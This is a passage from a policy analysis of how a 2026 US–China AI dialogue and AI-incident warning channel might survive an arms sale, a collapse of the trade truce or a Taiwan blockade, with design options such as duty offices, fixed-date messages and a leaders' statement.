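|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large arms sale to Taiwan | May continue alongside trade talks | Open but untested | Beijing may well postpone it | Open | Continue |
| Trade truce collapses, new chip controls | Stops with the trade talks | Depends on busy trade officials | Misses a meeting or two | Open | Probably continue |
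| Blockade or clash near Taiwan | Stops | Calls may go unanswered | Stops | Warnings arrive but may not be believed | Uncertain |

These are judgements based on a few older cases, most of them about weapons.

### A large arms sale

The White House has held up a $14 billion arms package for Taiwan. Trump and Xi are due to hold the last of their four planned 2026 meetings in mid-December. After that, Trump will have less reason to delay the sale, and Beijing less reason to react mildly.

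Beijing would probably cut military talks first, as it has before. It might spare the AI dialogue because that dialogue is grouped with trade talks. The eight measures it announced in August 2022 did not suspend trade negotiations. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (May 2026) judged that Beijing wanted to prevent new American tariffs and export controls, which gives it a reason to keep meeting Bessent's team.

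A separate AI dialogue could be more exposed to this kind of crisis. Like the nuclear consultations that China dropped in 2024, it would be a specialized forum that Beijing could give up without harming its trade interests. But Beijing announced the AI dialogue in May before Washington did, and may value it more than it valued the nuclear talks.

If Beijing did postpone a meeting, the halts of 2007 to 2010 suggest a break of between four months and a year. Much can happen in AI in four months. Brookings recounts that in April 2026 Anthropic announced a model it considered too dangerous for public release. The company released a restricted version in June, then withdrew it days later after a US export control order. Washington had lifted the controls on that version by mid-July.

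The incident channel would probably stay open, since an arms sale would not create an AI incident for either side to report. Fixed-date messages would probably continue too, because they take little effort and a government also protects itself by telling its rival whom to call. India and Pakistan still exchange their lists for the same reasons.

### A broken truce and new chip controls

The trade truce is fragile. In September the two governments extended it by only two months, to 10 January 2027. Bessent said at the time that China was buying the soybeans it had promised but lagging on a pledge to buy $17 billion of other farm goods, according to *Five key takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington* (2026). American officials also complained about deliveries of rare earths, metals used in magnets and electronics. In July a source familiar with the talks had told Axios that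 China's "continued escalations will have consequences".

The new chip rule of 16 November partly tested this scenario. It took effect immediately, on the day Trump left for Asia. Overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies must now identify their end users, and exporters need additional licences to sell chips to five countries, including Singapore and Malaysia (Tang, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, 2026). China's foreign ministry called the rule economic coercion that ran "counter to the common understandings reached by the two sides" (Xinhua, *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"*, 2026). The commerce ministry warned of countermeasures (EconoTimes, *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule*, 2026), but Xi still met Trump two days later.

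Something similar had happened in September. According to Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a Chinese commentary, American agencies accused six Chinese AI companies on 8 September of distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of another model. Beijing rejected the accusation but still attended the AI talks on 20 September. Both times, however, the truce was in force and a summit was days away. If the truce lapsed in January, the dialogue might have neither a truce nor an upcoming summit to protect it.

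Under the present arrangement, the dialogue would then probably stop along with the trade rounds. Bessent's team would also be short of time. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* points out that the Treasury has not traditionally had a major role on AI and that its secretary's small staff would be stretched just coordinating the other agencies. If the incident channel runs through the same people, a warning from Bessent in the week he raises tariffs could look like another form of pressure.

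A separate arrangement would help most in a trade crisis, because AI officials could keep meeting on their own schedule after the tariff negotiators had walked out. According to Brookings, Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official who wants tighter export controls, agrees that tightening them would not rule out cooperation on AI safety. But Beijing would also have to agree to keep the two issues separate. Because companies build AI with chips, skipping an AI meeting would be a more natural protest against chip controls than against an arms sale. Beijing would probably skip one or two meetings but leave the duty office open.

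### A blockade or clash in the Taiwan Strait

An incident in spring 2026 suggests what could go wrong. According to Huxiu's summary of a CNN report, an analyst at US Special Operations Command used an AI chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The chatbot produced a report with the false claim that the ship was carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran. Aircraft were in the air and troops had assembled to board the ship when a senior analyst reread the report and found it baseless. The Pentagon declined to comment, and a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said they did not know about the case.

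During a blockade, American and Chinese forces would be watching hundreds of ships at close range, and officers would have less time to check what they read. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026), of Tsinghua University in Beijing, warns that one side could mistake an erroneous warning or an unintended AI-enabled cyber action for a deliberate attack. Governments might have little time or information to tell the difference.

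The dialogue would stop under either arrangement. Washington might be the one to stop it, since it restricted military contacts after the 2001 collision. Sanctions and cancelled flights could also keep delegates at home.

The incident channel would matter most in such a crisis, but the precedents are poor. Chinese officials did not take American calls right after the 2001 collision or the 2023 balloon shootdown. If the AI channel connects Bessent with Vice Premier He Lifeng, who leads China's trade negotiations, Bessent would be preparing sanctions while He Lifeng planned for them. Unless the two governments settle whether this channel or the planned military one covers a military AI failure, each might also be waiting for news on a different line.

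A duty office would make a warning more likely to arrive, because it could receive a written message without any senior official agreeing to talk. Getting the recipient to believe the warning is harder, because a government that had attacked on purpose would also say that the attack was an accident caused by its AI system. The sender might also prefer to keep quiet, since a warning would reveal during a confrontation that one of its systems had failed.

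Years of routine, accurate messages would give an office some basis for judging an alarming one. They would do little to reduce the fear of revealing a weakness, which is greatest during a clash.

### What experts proposed in 2026

Most of the year's proposals start small. In July, Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander, writing for Brookings, proposed a dialogue without negotiation. Technical experts from both governments would regularly compare how they test models and reduce a short list of risks, such as cyberattacks and help with biological weapons. Each side would act on what it learned for its own reasons, without waiting for the other. MacCarthy and Schonander also suggested that the two sides might promise to contact each other between meetings when something urgent happens.

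The advantage of this design in a crisis is that a halt in meetings gives neither side an excuse to abandon its safety work, if that work doesn't depend on the other side's. The drawback is that neither side owes the other anything, so either can stay away without breaking a promise. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, similarly treats the September agreement as a voluntary confidence-building measure, meant to give rivals a clearer view of each other, rather than as arms control. At a Brookings event in October, James Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis also rejected an arms control approach for now, partly because negotiators lack the data they would need, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026).

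The Asia Society paper argues that the bigger obstacle is bureaucratic. In both countries, it says, the people with authority are not the ones who know how to test advanced models. It blames this gap for the collapse of the 2024 Geneva channel, which generalist diplomats and White House staff ran on the American side. It expects a layered arrangement to emerge over at least one or two years, with technical exchanges between expert bodies, political oversight above them and a few narrow confidence-building measures. In principle one layer could keep working while another froze, but in 2022 Beijing cancelled technical and political military talks together.

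The Institute for Security and Technology emphasizes preparation, including the habit of talking that Kelly and colleagues recommended. In May, Kelly and Beall's *Ahead of Beijing* described quiet preparatory meetings in Shanghai and Beijing, where they had argued that making common cause on AI risks "is not a concession". The institute's CATALINK project aims to build a resilient global communications system for preventing or containing conflict.

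Xiao's proposals overlap with these. She suggests that the relevant agencies first designate emergency contact points, which could later grow into a fuller crisis mechanism. She also wants a joint technical working group that meets regularly. She criticizes Washington for treating Chinese AI as a threat while asking to discuss shared risks, and Beijing for not publishing a clear agenda.

She also advises against new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a dialogue. Washington issued its chip rule in the month the next exchange was due. The advice is sensible, but if Beijing treated such restraint as a condition for dialogue, that would be a mild form of linkage.

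The reporting rules that Yuyuan Tantian described in October go further than any of these proposals. Huxiu's commentary adds that the two sides had not settled who decides whether an incident is a serious threat to national security, and that China did not want one side to set the threshold alone. Neither Xiao's proposal nor the Brookings proposal includes a rule for what should happen to the dialogue if a Taiwan crisis begins.

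### Design choices and their costs

Taking the dialogue out of the trade talks would protect it from a tariff war but could leave it more exposed to a dispute over Taiwan. The dialogue would also lose Bessent's access to Trump, and no other American agency is an obvious choice to run it. The Asia Society notes that the State Department's arms control bureau would suit talks about strategic stability, but thinks an arms control framework may be unworkable for the testing and release of commercial models. A compromise would be to leave Bessent and He in charge but give their AI staff a separate schedule and permission to meet when the trade rounds stop. That would keep most of the political backing, although either leader could still withdraw the permission.

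Routine notifications on fixed dates take little effort to send, and a missing one is obvious the same day, but they could become empty. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggests starting with incidents that are already public. Each government would still learn which events the other considers serious, and officials could argue about real examples instead of definitions. Chan told Newstimes that participants in long-running talks between Brookings and Tsinghua tried to write a shared glossary but could not agree on what "loss of control" means.

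A duty to meet within a set time of a request, like New START's 45-day limit, might help officials who already favour meeting, but 45 days would be far too slow for a clash at sea. American officials would worry that Beijing could use the rule to summon them to discuss chip controls, so the agreement would have to list the permitted subjects. R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* supports crisis channels but warns against drifting towards enforceable limits on AI. A duty to attend a meeting would not limit any company's models, but opponents might still see it as a first step towards such limits.

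The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the obvious American candidate to supply the channel's named technical staff. It is the government's main pool of expertise in testing advanced models, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI voluntarily let it evaluate theirs. But it has no regulatory power. A channel also needs continuity, and in April 2026 the White House forced out CAISI's new head four days after he started, according to the Asia Society.

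China has no direct equivalent. Its AI Safety and Development Association is a network of institutions that does not test models itself, although several members do. One member, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, is on the US Entity List, which restricts exports to the organizations on it, and this would make its participation awkward. Technical staff also can't make commitments for their governments, so the Brookings paper recommends that each delegation pair experts with senior officials.

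A duty office also needs both someone who can understand the warning and someone who can wake a minister. Intelligence agencies have many of the right people, but the Asia Society doubts that the National Security Agency, the American signals intelligence service, belongs in the early talks.

Xiao recommends third countries or virtual meetings for exchanges between scientists, who may fear that taking part will make later travel difficult. Official delegations could also meet this way, with a venue agreed in advance. Naming a second city would take little effort and would help if sanctions or flight bans blocked the first. Video would be more limiting, because officials would not discuss a model's weaknesses on a line that others might intercept.

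American companies are unlikely to let officials discuss their failures with Beijing if the details may leak. But secrecy also makes it easy to let a dialogue lapse, and outsiders still can't tell whether the exchange due in November took place. The US–Soviet commission announced its meetings but kept their contents private, a practice that would suit AI well. A published calendar would make a missed meeting visible, which would embarrass a government that hoped to let the dialogue lapse quietly. But it could also tempt a government to skip a meeting as a public protest.

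Trump and Xi could issue a statement in Miami in December that warnings should continue during a crisis. It would not be binding, and the two governments might not mean the same thing by it. Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, found that after the May summit both claimed to have achieved stability but described it differently. The statement could still be worth having because, as Chan stresses, official talks need a "green light from the top in China". In 2023, the military channels reopened only after the two presidents had met. A Chinese duty officer who receives an American warning during a blockade will be safer answering it if Xi has already said that such warnings should continue.

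The wording should be narrow. It could commit both sides to send and acknowledge warnings about AI incidents whatever happens to their other talks, without committing them to continue the dialogue. A promise to continue the dialogue through a war scare would not be credible, and breaking it could discredit the promise about warnings. AsiaOne reported that Bessent has already said the understanding on keeping humans involved in major military operations has "nothing to do with competition", but he was speaking only for the United States.

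The fixed-date messages, the second venue and the leaders' statement would cost the least. The duty offices would cost more, but only they would make much difference in the first hours of a clash.

### Objections to protecting the channel

The more Washington values the AI channel, the more leverage Beijing gains by threatening to suspend it. But past suspensions won Beijing little, and walking out may also hurt its reputation. Stokes (2026), of the Center for a New American Security, argues that if China withdrew from talks on military AI, Washington would look responsible and Beijing uncooperative. That depends on other governments blaming Beijing, which they might not do if it walked out over a very large US arms sale to Taiwan. Washington's best defence is to build a channel that China also needs, and to avoid pleading for the next meeting.

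Beijing has the opposite worry. Some Chinese officers have seen safety arrangements at sea as a way for American ships and aircraft to operate near China with less risk. They could see a crisis line for AI the same way, because American commanders might use automated systems more freely if they thought they could explain away an error.

Some American arguments for the dialogue will not reassure Beijing. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Jeannette Chu, a former export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing, said talks show Washington where China's AI is going, including vulnerabilities Washington might exploit. Restricting the channel to runaway models and misuse by criminals or terrorists would answer much of this concern. But it would also exclude military errors like the one over the cargo ship, where the channel could be most useful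 during a blockade.

Harding's objection to bargaining with arms sales applies here too, since officials might hold back pressure on Beijing to protect the talks. The stalled $14 billion package lends some support to this concern, although Washington was probably protecting the summits rather than the AI dialogue. The November chip rule is evidence against the concern. An insulated channel should reduce the temptation to hold back, because a president who expects warnings to continue after an arms sale has less reason to delay it.

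The hardest objection to answer is that AI is part of the dispute. American and Soviet delegates discussed missiles that both governments had agreed to limit, whereas Washington and Beijing are each trying to get ahead of the other in AI. The Institute for Peace and Diplomacy (2026) cites McGuire's judgement that Beijing's priorities are driven mainly by the risk of falling further behind the United States, not by the danger of terrorists using powerful models. If so, Beijing may care more about chips than about anything on the safety agenda, and it would lose little by halting the dialogue.

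A narrow remit helps the channel in a crisis. Huxiu's commentary describes the incident line as a way to handle accidents, not the AI race. The Asia Society suggests that nuclear, biological and chemical misuse may be the most workable early subject, since neither government wants such capabilities to spread. Cyberattacks also appear on almost every list of shared risks, but they are a much worse test of goodwill because each government suspects the other of carrying them out.
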